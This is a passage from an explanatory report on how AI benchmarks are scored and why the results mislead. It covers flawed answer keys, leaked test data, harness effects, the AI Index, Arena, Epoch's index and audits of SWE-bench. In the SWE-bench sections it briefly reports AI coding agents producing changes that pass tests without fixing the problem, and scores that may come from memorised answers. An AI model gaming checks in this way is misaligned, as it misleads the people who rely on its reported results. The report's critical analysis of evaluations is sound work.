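where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $z_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Under this formula a more able model has a better chance on every question. Models that get one question right should therefore tend to get the others right too. If strong models fail a question that weaker ones pass, the question itself may be at fault.

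The researchers ranked each benchmark's questions by how poorly they correlated with the rest, and reviewers checked the worst 50. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the MedQA questions. Across the benchmarks, reviewers found faults in the questions, such as references to a missing photograph, as well as in the answer keys and the grading. On one GSM8K problem that asks for a total price, the grading program accepted "$7" but marked "$7.00" wrong.

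Stanford HAI's *AI Index* presents the results as shares of invalid questions, from 2% on MMLU's high-school mathematics to 42% on GSM8K, but these numbers appear to be counts out of the 50 questions that the reviewers checked in each set. Truong and colleagues give 84% as their highest rate, which is 42 out of 50. Any percentage of 50 questions also has to be even, while the *AI Index* chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. If so, the reviewers found 2 invalid questions among the 50 most suspicious in the mathematics set, 23 in MedQA and 42 in GSM8K.

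Even the correct figure of 84% is a poor guide to GSM8K as a whole, because the reviewers checked only questions that were likely to have problems. An earlier review had marked 88 of 997 questions, about 9%, as invalid because they were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. Truong's team found 16 more. When they also counted grading faults, roughly 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid, nearly all for reasons like the "$7.00" example.

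Dropping doubtful questions did not change the ranking of models on the medical benchmarks, but on GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top after the benchmark was revised.

The method can wrongly flag a good question, because one that draws on an unusual skill will also correlate poorly with the others. It can also miss a fault when the models come from the same few developers, because such models tend to make the same mistakes. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

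The filter behind Humanity's Last Exam probably let in errors as well. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter as a hard one. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, estimated that published research contradicts the answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it among the nine tests in the current index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in October 2026, almost the same as the 67.7% that Anthropic reports for the full exam with tools. The similar scores don't show that the faulty questions had little effect on scores, because different organisations ran the two tests and the refinement may have removed easy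 questions along with faulty ones.

FrontierMath had the most errors relative to its reputation. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems were faulty. If all of those faults made a right answer count as wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored about 62% on the original Tier 4. Some of the jump from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 in the table above presumably comes from better answer keys.

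The errors also cast doubt on an older estimate of what models could do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and still did not solve when Epoch ran each one 100 more times. The failures on some of these problems may have come from wrong answers in the key, though at the time they seemed to show a limit of the models.

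### Leaked questions

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which raises the suspicion that this access inflates its models' scores. To check, Epoch compared scores on the material OpenAI had with scores on the material Epoch had held back. On the original Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 it couldn't. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the second. If leaked answers had helped, scores should have been higher on the problems OpenAI could see. On the easier tiers, OpenAI had all 290 problems but only 237 of the solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Epoch considers neither this gap nor GPT-5.4 Pro's gap on Tier 4 statistically significant.

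A similar check in cybersecurity was less reassuring. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that those flaws had appeared in models' training data, so it built a second set from flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on the second set, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, down from 78.5% on the original. The older flaws may have leaked into the training data, or the newer ones may be harder to exploit. Scores from human experts on both sets would help to distinguish between these explanations.

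### Tools, software and repeated attempts

A model's score also depends on the tools it can use. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, scored 56.8% on the exam of the same name without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code. Websites discuss the exam's questions, so a model that searches may find answers there. Anthropic blocked the sites it knew of, had another model read the transcripts, and counted any answer taken from such a site as wrong. If tools add about eight points, they explain only a small part of the rise from 8% to 74.2%.

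The harness can matter far more. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules a system has to work out, isn't an expert examination, but it provides a clean comparison. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The second setup also cost less, at $19,000 against $26,000.

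Some scores combine answers from two models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block certain science questions, and testers could choose to send those to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened in about 8% of tasks across its index, mostly on examinations such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Fable 5 came first with the older model's help, but *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that its standing dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures.

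Repeated attempts can also raise a score if it counts the best of several tries. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems in each of two runs, but not the same six, so the two runs together solved eight. When GPT-5.2 Pro set its record of 15, the total solved by at least one model was 17. Saying that AI has solved a problem is therefore a weaker claim than saying that a particular model solves problems like it, and a user can't learn from either claim how often one attempt will succeed.

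### The bar examination and the choice of comparison group

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, with a score of 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test-takers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) re-estimated GPT-4's percentile against other groups of test-takers, because the top-10% figure appeared to rest on data from February sittings, when many candidates are retaking an exam they failed the previous July.

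| Comparison group | Whole examination | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th | Not estimated |
| July test-takers | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test-takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

Every row uses the same GPT-4 score of 298 points, but the comparison changes. GPT-4 easily cleared the pass mark, but compared with people qualified to practise, in the last row, it was about average overall and poor at the part closest to a lawyer's writing. Martínez also reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but doubted the essay grades, because the graders had not followed the official procedure. Current models are far stronger, and these percentiles are now only of historical interest. The comparison group still needs checking whenever a company gives a percentile or calls a score "PhD-level".

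### What these tasks have in common

The tasks on these tests are self-contained, with the whole problem given in writing. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues required precise, unambiguous questions and prohibited open-ended ones.

Most of the tasks are also short. A specialist typically finishes an examination question in minutes or hours, even if it needs deep knowledge, and a contest ends the same day or the next. The Erdős problems are longer tasks, since people had failed to solve them for years and a model gets three days, but the result is still a single finished proof.

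Finally, nearly all of these problems have verifiable answers, which also makes them suitable for training with automatic rewards. Olympiad proofs need human markers, but they follow an agreed scheme and usually reach a clear verdict.

Phan and colleagues wrote that high accuracy on their exam would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not alone suggest that a model can do research on its own. The open problems go further than the exam because nobody knew the answers. But people had still done part of the work before a model began. For FrontierMath Erdős, the mathematician Thomas Bloom picked out the significant problems, and each already had a precise statement in Lean.

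## How annual AI indexes combine benchmark results

Most readers see the results of examinations like these merged into a chart or ranking, and the best known comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, published in April 2026. Its chapter on technical performance covers topics from science questions to household robots. Several contrasts that people now quote about AI, including the one between the medal and the clocks, come from the two pages of highlights at the start of that chapter. Some of those highlights mean something different when read alongside the rest of the chapter.

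### Scores as a share of the human baseline

Stanford HAI collects scores from leaderboards, public repositories and AI companies' own papers, blog posts and product announcements. It assumes the companies' figures are accurate. The scores are current as of early 2026, and newer models have since passed many of them.

A score of 70% can be excellent on one benchmark and poor on another. For its main chart, the team therefore takes the best score that any model achieved in a year and divides it by the human baseline:

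$$R_{b,t} = 100 \times \frac{\max_m \, s_{m,b,t}}{h_b}$$

Here $s_{m,b,t}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ in year $t$, and $h_b$ is the human baseline. A value of 105 means the best model scored 5% higher than the human baseline. On GPQA Diamond, a set of specialist science questions, the best model of 2025 scored 93.0% and the expert baseline is 81.2%, which gives $100 \times 93.0 / 81.2 \approx 115$.

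The chart shows eleven benchmarks in this way, with a line at 100 marking the human baseline. The table below applies the formula to six benchmarks from the chapter, three of which (GPQA Diamond, MMMU and OSWorld) are on the chart.

| Benchmark | Tasks | People | Best model, early 2026 | Model as % of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 81.2% (experts) | 93.0% | 115 |
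| MMMU | College-level questions with pictures | 88.6% (best expert) | 88.2% | 100 |
| WebArena | Tasks on websites | 78.2% | 74.3% | 95 |
| OSWorld | Tasks on a desktop computer | 72.4% (computer science students) | 66.3% | 92 |
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant | 92% | 74.5% | 81 |
| ClockBench | Reading clocks | 90.7% (five people) | 50.6% | 56 |

The single line at 100 stands for the best expert on one benchmark and for students on another. Human scores also depend on the test conditions. On LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, experts limited to 15 minutes scored 53.7%, and the best model scored 57.7%. The formula would give the model 107, but the experts might well have scored higher than the model with an hour each.

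The ratio can also mislead near the top of the scale. It cannot exceed $100/h_b$, which is 123 for GPQA Diamond and 110 for ClockBench, so a line that flattens just above 100 may only mean that scores are near the test's maximum. Because the ratio compares successes, it understates some differences in errors. On GPQA Diamond, the experts missed 18.8% of the questions and the best model missed 7.0%, a little over a third as many, yet the model's ratio is only 115.

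The chart shows the highest score on each benchmark across all models, so it doesn't describe any one model that a customer could buy. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best MMMU score, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the best OSWorld score and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High the best ClockBench score.

### The medal and the clocks

The highlight about the Olympiad names Gemini Deep Think as the gold medallist, then gives 50.1% as the score of "the top model" on ClockBench. Much of the press read these as two results from one system, which is an easy reading of the wording. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) attributed the 50.1% to "the same top-tier model" that won the medal. VentureBeat (2026) credited Gemini Deep Think with 50.1% and a model it called GPT-4.5 High with 50.6%.

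Later in the chapter, Stanford HAI gives the top score as 50.6%, by GPT-5.4 High in March 2026. The 50.1% is probably a slip, because each leaderboard score is based on a whole number of clocks out of 180, and 90 clocks would be 50.0% and 91 would be 50.6%. Gemini Deep Think is not among the 15 models on the chapter's ClockBench chart or the 20 on an older leaderboard at ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*.

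The medal winner would probably have scored below 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google model publicly available when Deep Think earned its gold, scored 18.9%. The chapter also contains a contrast within one model, or nearly so, since Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena chatbot ranking in March 2026 but read 8.9% of the clocks correctly. So although the press had the facts wrong, a model can be among the best in the world at one thing and very poor at telling the time.

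Alek Safar built ClockBench in September 2025. As The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* describes it, Safar drew 36 clock designs, with varied numerals, hands, backgrounds and orientations, and made five clocks from each. Every one of the 180 clocks comes with four questions:

1. Is the time on the clock possible, and if so, what is it?
2. What will the time be after a given interval?
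3. Where will a hand point after turning through a given angle?
4. What time is it in another time zone?

Some clocks deliberately show impossible times. Safar set a margin of error for each clock, with a wider margin for clocks that have only an hour hand. Most of the clocks are private so developers can't train on them.

At launch, five people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, while the best of eleven models read 13.3%. The people's median error was three minutes. The models' median errors ranged from one hour to about three hours, and random guessing on a twelve-hour dial would produce a median error of three hours. Clocks with Roman numerals were particularly hard, with 3.2% accuracy.

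When a model read a clock correctly, it nearly always answered the other three questions correctly, so the failure lay in reading the time from the picture, not in the arithmetic. A study in IEEE Internet Computing that Stanford HAI summarises looked at why models misread clocks. After extra training on 5,000 artificial clock images, models improved on familiar styles but not on photographs of real clocks or on dials with unusual features. Once a model confused the hour hand with the minute hand, it also got worse at judging where the hands pointed.

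AI clock-reading has improved quickly since the benchmark's launch. As of September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Max read 66.7% of the clocks, compared with a human baseline of 90.7% (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*). Comparing that score with the 13.3% Gemini 2.5 Pro got at launch exaggerates the progress, because the benchmark changed in between. Gemini 2.5 Pro's own score rose to 18.9%, and the other launch models on both lists also gained a little. Measured from 18.9%, the best score still more than tripled in a year.

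Illingworth argues that the gap in clock-reading closed because someone turned the task into a benchmark, and clocks have right answers and endless labelled examples. This fits the explanation based on training on checkable answers, although a gap of 24 points remains.

Newer visual tests show a similar gap. In October 2026, Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian released Humanity's Sixth Sense, which has 522 questions about still images and videos, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones or who in a room has unspoken authority. People scored 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%, according to the Russian article *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). The test's makers attributed 94% of more than 8,500 wrong answers to vision errors and 5% to logic errors. Letting the models reason for longer did not help.

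Neither test measures how common such gaps are. Safar designed ClockBench to be easy for people and hard for AI, so it has the same selection problem as the popular examples of Moravec's paradox.

### Repairs to software "near 100%"

Stanford HAI writes that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. The Decoder and VentureBeat both repeated this as if models now solved nearly every problem.

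The sentence comes from the discussion of the main chart, which plots performance relative to the human baseline. The chapter gives the raw results 25 pages later. In February 2026 the best model under a shared harness, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 76.8% of the repair problems, and most of the other leading models solved between 70% and 76%.

The two figures are consistent if the human baseline is about 78%, since $76.8 / 0.98 \approx 78$. But the chapter doesn't give the human baseline for SWE-bench Verified or say who set it, so readers can't check this. The chart may also be based on a higher score that a company reported with its own harness. OpenAI has dropped the benchmark because of its flawed tests and leaked solutions.

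VentureBeat made a similar mistake with units when it reported that models "improved 30%" in a year on Humanity's Last Exam. Their scores rose 30 percentage points, from under 10% to 38.3%. A 30% increase would have taken them to about 13%.

### "One in three attempts"

According to another highlight, AI agents still fail roughly one in three attempts on structured benchmarks. The figure comes from OSWorld, where the best score was 66.3%. A VentureBeat headline called the benchmark attempts "production attempts", which would mean attempts in companies' live systems, but the article itself keeps the original wording.

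OSWorld consists of 369 tasks on real operating systems, such as editing files or moving information between programs, but none of them involve systems in live use. A typical student finishes a task in about two minutes. Computer science students solved about 72% of the tasks, and the best agent scored within about six points of them.

Students failed 28% of these two-minute tasks, which suggests that many of the tasks are fiddly or that the grading is strict. The agents' 66.3% success rate can seem too low for practical use on its own, but almost good enough when compared with the students' results. Neither impression predicts how agents would perform in an office, where tasks last longer and mistakes have consequences.

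Failure rates on the chapter's other agent benchmarks are quite different. The best models failed 7% of the tasks on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and about 30% on τ-bench, where an agent deals with a customer while following a company's rules. On GAIA they failed about 25% of the tasks and people failed 8%, a much wider gap than on OSWorld. The "one in three" failure rate is therefore accurate for OSWorld but only a rough estimate for agents in general.

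### Robots in simulated homes

The highlights also compare robots' 89.4% success rate on RLBench, which is run in simulation, with their success in "only 12% of real household tasks". Stanford HAI presents this gap as the difference between a predictable laboratory and an unpredictable home.

The 12% figure also comes from a simulated benchmark, BEHAVIOR-1K, which covers a thousand everyday activities in virtual homes. The activities are real only in that they come from surveys of what people want robots to do. In the 2025 competition, the winning team fully completed 12.4% of the tasks. Its Q-score, which gives partial credit for finished steps, was 26%.

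RLBench tests 18 short manipulations, such as stacking objects, after 100 demonstrations of each. In BEHAVIOR-1K, the robot has to move around a simulated home and carry out a long sequence of actions. The contrast in their results is therefore evidence that long, varied tasks are much harder for robots than short, rehearsed ones. It is little help in estimating how much performance drops between a simulation and a physical house, because neither benchmark involves a physical house.

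For physical tasks, the chapter covers deployments rather than benchmark scores. A humanoid robot from Figure AI spent 11 months at a BMW plant and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Waymo's driverless taxis were making about 450,000 trips a week in late 2025, mostly in good weather, and people off-site could step in. Machines can evidently work reliably outside a laboratory when people limit the task or the surroundings.

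A newer test has the same pattern as the older ones. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot through ten tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of 100 attempts and that every model earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. Some apparent limits of a model come from its control software. In a separate experiment with physical arms, changing only that software raised Astra's success at standing bottles upright from five attempts in ten to all ten and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4.

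### Limits that the AI Index states

Stanford HAI acknowledges many of these problems. It warns that the main chart includes only tasks that testers can evaluate in a structured way and may miss much of what practical use requires. It also says that strong scores, even technically valid ones, do not always lead to real-world usefulness.

The chapter notes that independent testers have found models scoring lower than their developers reported, and that companies prompt their models in different ways, which makes comparisons unreliable. These warnings apply to the index itself, because it takes company figures as accurate. Its main chart uses each year's best score, so it will tend to pick up the most inflated figure.

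The chapter also warns of gaps in what is measured. Most benchmarks test a model alone, while in practice people often supervise it, correct it and use its output. The chapter describes a proposal for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. It adds that tests of cooperation between agents, and of robots in the physical world, remain underdeveloped because they are hard to repeat under the same conditions.

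### A weighted average

A company choosing between models needs something the main chart doesn't offer, a score for each model. Artificial Analysis computes one from its own tests. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index combines nine benchmarks in four categories, and Artificial Analysis gives each category a quarter of the total:

$$I = 0.25\,K + 0.25\,C + 0.25\,S + 0.25\,G$$

where $K$ is knowledge work, $C$ is coding, $S$ is science and $G$ is a general category. The method is simple to follow, and because one organisation runs all the tests, it avoids the problem of self-reported scores.

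An average hides how much a model's abilities vary across categories. A hypothetical model that scores 85 in coding and science and 39 in the other two categories would have an index of 62, and so would a model that scores 62 in all four. A software company would want the first and a law firm the second. The publisher also chose to weight the categories equally, and nothing in the data shows that coding should count as much as science.

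The choice of tests and their weights changes often. In June 2026, the heaviest component of version 4.1 was GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, at 20%, while Humanity's Last Exam had 12% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5 drops GDPval-AA and keeps only four of June's nine tests, all in revised editions. Small updates can also shift scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) said that better grading models had raised them slightly.

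Totals from different versions are therefore on different scales. Claude Opus 5 led in August with 63. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that several newer models were tied at 62 in late November if testers ran Claude Fable 5.2 at its second-highest setting. Putting the two numbers on one graph would make AI appear to have got slightly worse over the autumn. For this reason, Raschka's (2026) online gallery of models keeps the old and new totals in separate fields.

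The tie at 62 also depends on the setting. Fable 5.2 leads at its highest setting, which costs far more to run. A single index number doesn't include the price, and Mowshowitz notes that on OpenAI's own charts, its models reach a given score much more cheaply.

### Votes between pairs of answers

Arena, formerly LMArena, involves no answer key. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ depends only on the difference between their ratings:

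$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

Stanford HAI uses these ratings to compare countries. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464, which the report describes as a 2.7% lead. That percentage is not meaningful because the formula uses only differences between ratings. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction, but the lead would drop to 1.6%. The 39-point difference is more informative because it implies that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

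The top four companies were within 25 points of each other, so the same calculation gives a split of at most 54 to 46 between any two of them. Their models may be nearly equal. Visitors may also be asking questions that any of the leading models can answer, and so vote based on style.

People can vote for an answer they like even if it is wrong. Singh and colleagues (2025), whose critique Stanford HAI summarises, point to biases towards an answer's position, length or style, none of which has to do with accuracy. They also question the ranking itself.

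A company that can test several variants of a model privately and list only the best is likely to get an inflated rating. If ten variants are equally good and each rating has a random error of about 10 points, the highest of the ten will on average be some 15 points too high. That is a large error when 25 points separate the top four companies. Meta faced criticism in 2025 for using specialised variants of Llama 4 to climb leaderboards, and disputed claims that it had also trained on test data.

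Second, some companies get more Arena conversation data than others. Singh and colleagues found that this extra data improves a model's results on tests derived from Arena, so part of a high rating may reflect training on Arena-style prompts. This is the same problem as training on the test task, except that the model learns what voters prefer instead of the correct answers.

### A common scale for capability and difficulty

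Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, so no single one can track long-term progress. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, comparing their difficulty wherever the same models have been tested on more than one. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains the principle, which is circular but workable. A model counts as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it.

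The formula is close to the one that researchers used to find faulty questions in GSM8K, but it applies to whole benchmarks:

$$s_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $s_{m,b}$ is the expected score, between 0 and 1, of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope $\alpha_b$ measures how fast scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI notes that a benchmark with a steep slope goes from nearly impossible to saturated within a short stretch of the capability scale. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that slopes differ because of how question difficulty is spread. A benchmark whose questions are similarly difficult is very sensitive over a narrow range, while one with mixed difficulty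 covers a wider range but has fewer questions at each level, which makes its results noisier.

In a table from Epoch AI, for example, GPT-5 mini at medium effort has an ECI of about 142. It scored 78% on a mock version of AIME, the school competition, and 19% on FrontierMath. Epoch estimates every slope from the data, but for simplicity this example uses 0.1 for both.

1. A score of 78% corresponds to $\sigma(1.27)$. Then $0.1 \times (142 - D) = 1.27$, and the difficulty of the mock AIME is about 129.
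2. A score of 19% corresponds to $\sigma(-1.45)$, so the difficulty of FrontierMath is about 156.5.
3. GPT-5 nano at high effort has an ECI of about 139. Its expected score on FrontierMath is $\sigma(0.1 \times (139 - 156.5))$, or roughly 15%.

The smaller model actually scored 8%. The assumed slope could be wrong, chance may have played a part, or the model may be worse at this kind of mathematics than its overall number implies. A real fit uses many models and benchmarks at once and finds the values that minimize the overall error. It can then place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

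As with Arena's ratings, only differences on the scale are meaningful. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any expected score, so it makes no sense to call a model at 166 "1% better" than one at 164. With a slope of 0.1, those two points would correspond to a gap of about five percentage points on a benchmark where both models score around 50%.

Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 155.6 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a range from 152.3 to 163.1, and GPT-5 a score of 150.0, with a range from 147.3 to 156.3. The ranges overlap even though the models came out six months apart. The index is therefore much less reliable for ranking models with close scores than for comparing models released a year or two apart, which is what Epoch built it to do.

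Errors in the component benchmarks also affect the index. GPT-5 mini's 19% comes from the early version of FrontierMath, before Epoch corrected its faulty problems. The formula mostly treats wrong answer keys as extra difficulty. This has little effect on comparisons between weak models but matters more for the strongest ones, because the formula's curve rises toward 100% as capability increases, and no model can reach 100% on a faulty test.

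Finally, a single number is adequate only if one dimension of capability is enough, and specialised versions of the index give some reason for caution. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (September 2026), Lee ranked GPT-6 Astra first overall with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. A programmer who chose by the overall index would have picked the second-best model for the job, though the gap may be within the error.

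Epoch has also compared its index with models' performance on work it needed done. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's staff. None, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

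## Controlled tests with stricter graders, changed questions and repeated runs

A model can lead an index and still fall short of what an employer expects. The index doesn't show why, because almost everything differs between a benchmark and a job. In a controlled test, researchers keep the model or the task the same and change one thing, such as who grades the work, how a question is worded, or how many times in a row the model has to succeed.

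### The same code changes under two graders

The best-studied case is SWE-bench Verified. Each of its problems began as a real fault report or request on GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers share code. The developers of one of 12 Python projects had already dealt with the report and written tests along with their fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring:

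1. The model receives the text of the report and the project's code from before the fix.
2. It edits the code without seeing the tests.
3. A program runs the tests that failed on the old code and should now pass.
4. The program also runs tests that passed on the old code, in case the edit broke something else.

The edit counts as correct only if it passes every test. The original 2023 set contained many vague reports and tests that rejected good fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

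In a real project, a maintainer (one of the people who look after the code) reads each proposed change, called a pull request or PR. Even if the change passes the tests, the maintainer may send it back because it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something that no test covers.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares automated tests with maintainers' review on the same code. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest), who together covered 95 of its 500 problems. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Judging by the counts in METR's appendix, 265 of the changes had passed the automated tests and 31 had failed.

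As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Part of the disagreement was over finishing touches, since they rated about 85% of these changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable. They also worked without the automated checks that a project normally runs.

If maintainers turn down a third of perfectly good human work, some of their rejections of AI work must be noise too. METR therefore divides the maintainers' acceptance rate by the human rate:

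$$m^* = \frac{m}{0.68}$$

If the maintainers would merge a model's changes on 34% of the problems, the model gets an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because the human changes pass all the tests by design.

Before the adjustment, the tests' pass rate was on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate, and after it the gap was 24.2 points. Those two gaps are enough to recover the averages behind them. If $a$ is the tests' average pass rate and $m$ the maintainers' unadjusted rate, then

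$$a - m = 34.9 \quad\text{and}\quad a - \frac{m}{0.68} = 24.2,$$

which gives $m \approx 23$ and $a \approx 58$. The agents passed the tests on about 58% of the problems, and the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. So roughly four in ten changes that passed the tests would still fail review after the adjustment, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good human work and good AI work at the same rate, and 47 human changes is a small sample for estimating that rate. The 68% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 81%, and METR's own intervals don't include this uncertainty. At those extremes the gap would be about 16 or 30 points, so there is clearly a gap, though its size is uncertain.

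The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes passed the tests but didn't fix the reported problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its changes passed without solving the problem. Claude 4 Opus's changes were accepted only slightly more often than 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many problems that 3.7 Sonnet had failed outright, they fell short only on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

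METR cautions that this result may understate the agents' ability, because each agent had a single attempt, while human developers usually get comments and revise. Many of the style problems might disappear after one round of feedback or with better instructions. However, the maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents.

The agents are also old, dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. The runs appear to predate a February 2026 upgrade to the testing harness that, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, improved models' scores significantly. The rejection rates are therefore weak evidence about current agents. The study is better evidence that passing tests and satisfying a maintainer are different achievements. METR also estimates that scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests. That estimate is much less certain, and it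 shrinks to an insignificant 4.1 points when the sample includes only models that were the best available at release.

### Tests that reject good answers

METR's study found tests that were too lenient, whereas OpenAI found many that were too strict. OpenAI audited only 138 problems, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and found 59.4% of them flawed. Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

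The most common flaw was that the tests required details the problem description never mentioned. One problem called for type hints in diagrams, but its tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another, the original developers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests checked all three even though the description covered only one.

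Some models passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the fact that the project had added it in a particular release. On problems like this, a high score may come from memorized project history.

METR had also checked for over-strict tests and found almost none. Its maintainers reviewed failed changes on 27 problems and judged that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change on only one. This conflicts less with OpenAI's finding than it seems to, because OpenAI asked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether the rejected solution was correct. A model's code can be wrong even when the test it fails is too strict. METR's sample was also small and covered only three of the projects.

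When OpenAI withdrew the benchmark in February 2026, it recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but it retracted that recommendation five months later, as Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them, and AI agents working with a researcher confirmed 200 as broken. A separate group of software engineers counted 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

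By then the best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound ones would score only 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. One reason is that some flaws made tasks easier. On 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Wrong passes and wrong failures can partly cancel out in the total, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that the individual verdicts are right.

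### A benchmark that grades like a maintainer

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt to build maintainers' judgment into the grading. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote FrontierCode's 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each.

Every task has a list of criteria, some of which are blockers, meaning that a failure would stop the maintainer from merging the change. The rest cover matters like readability. The score for one attempt is

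$$S = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{if the attempt meets every blocker} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the attempt meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. Programs check whatever they can. For instance, they run the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where those tests ought to fail. A language model grades the softer qualities. To avoid the `get_annotation` problem, another model adapts the tests to the names that the agent chose.

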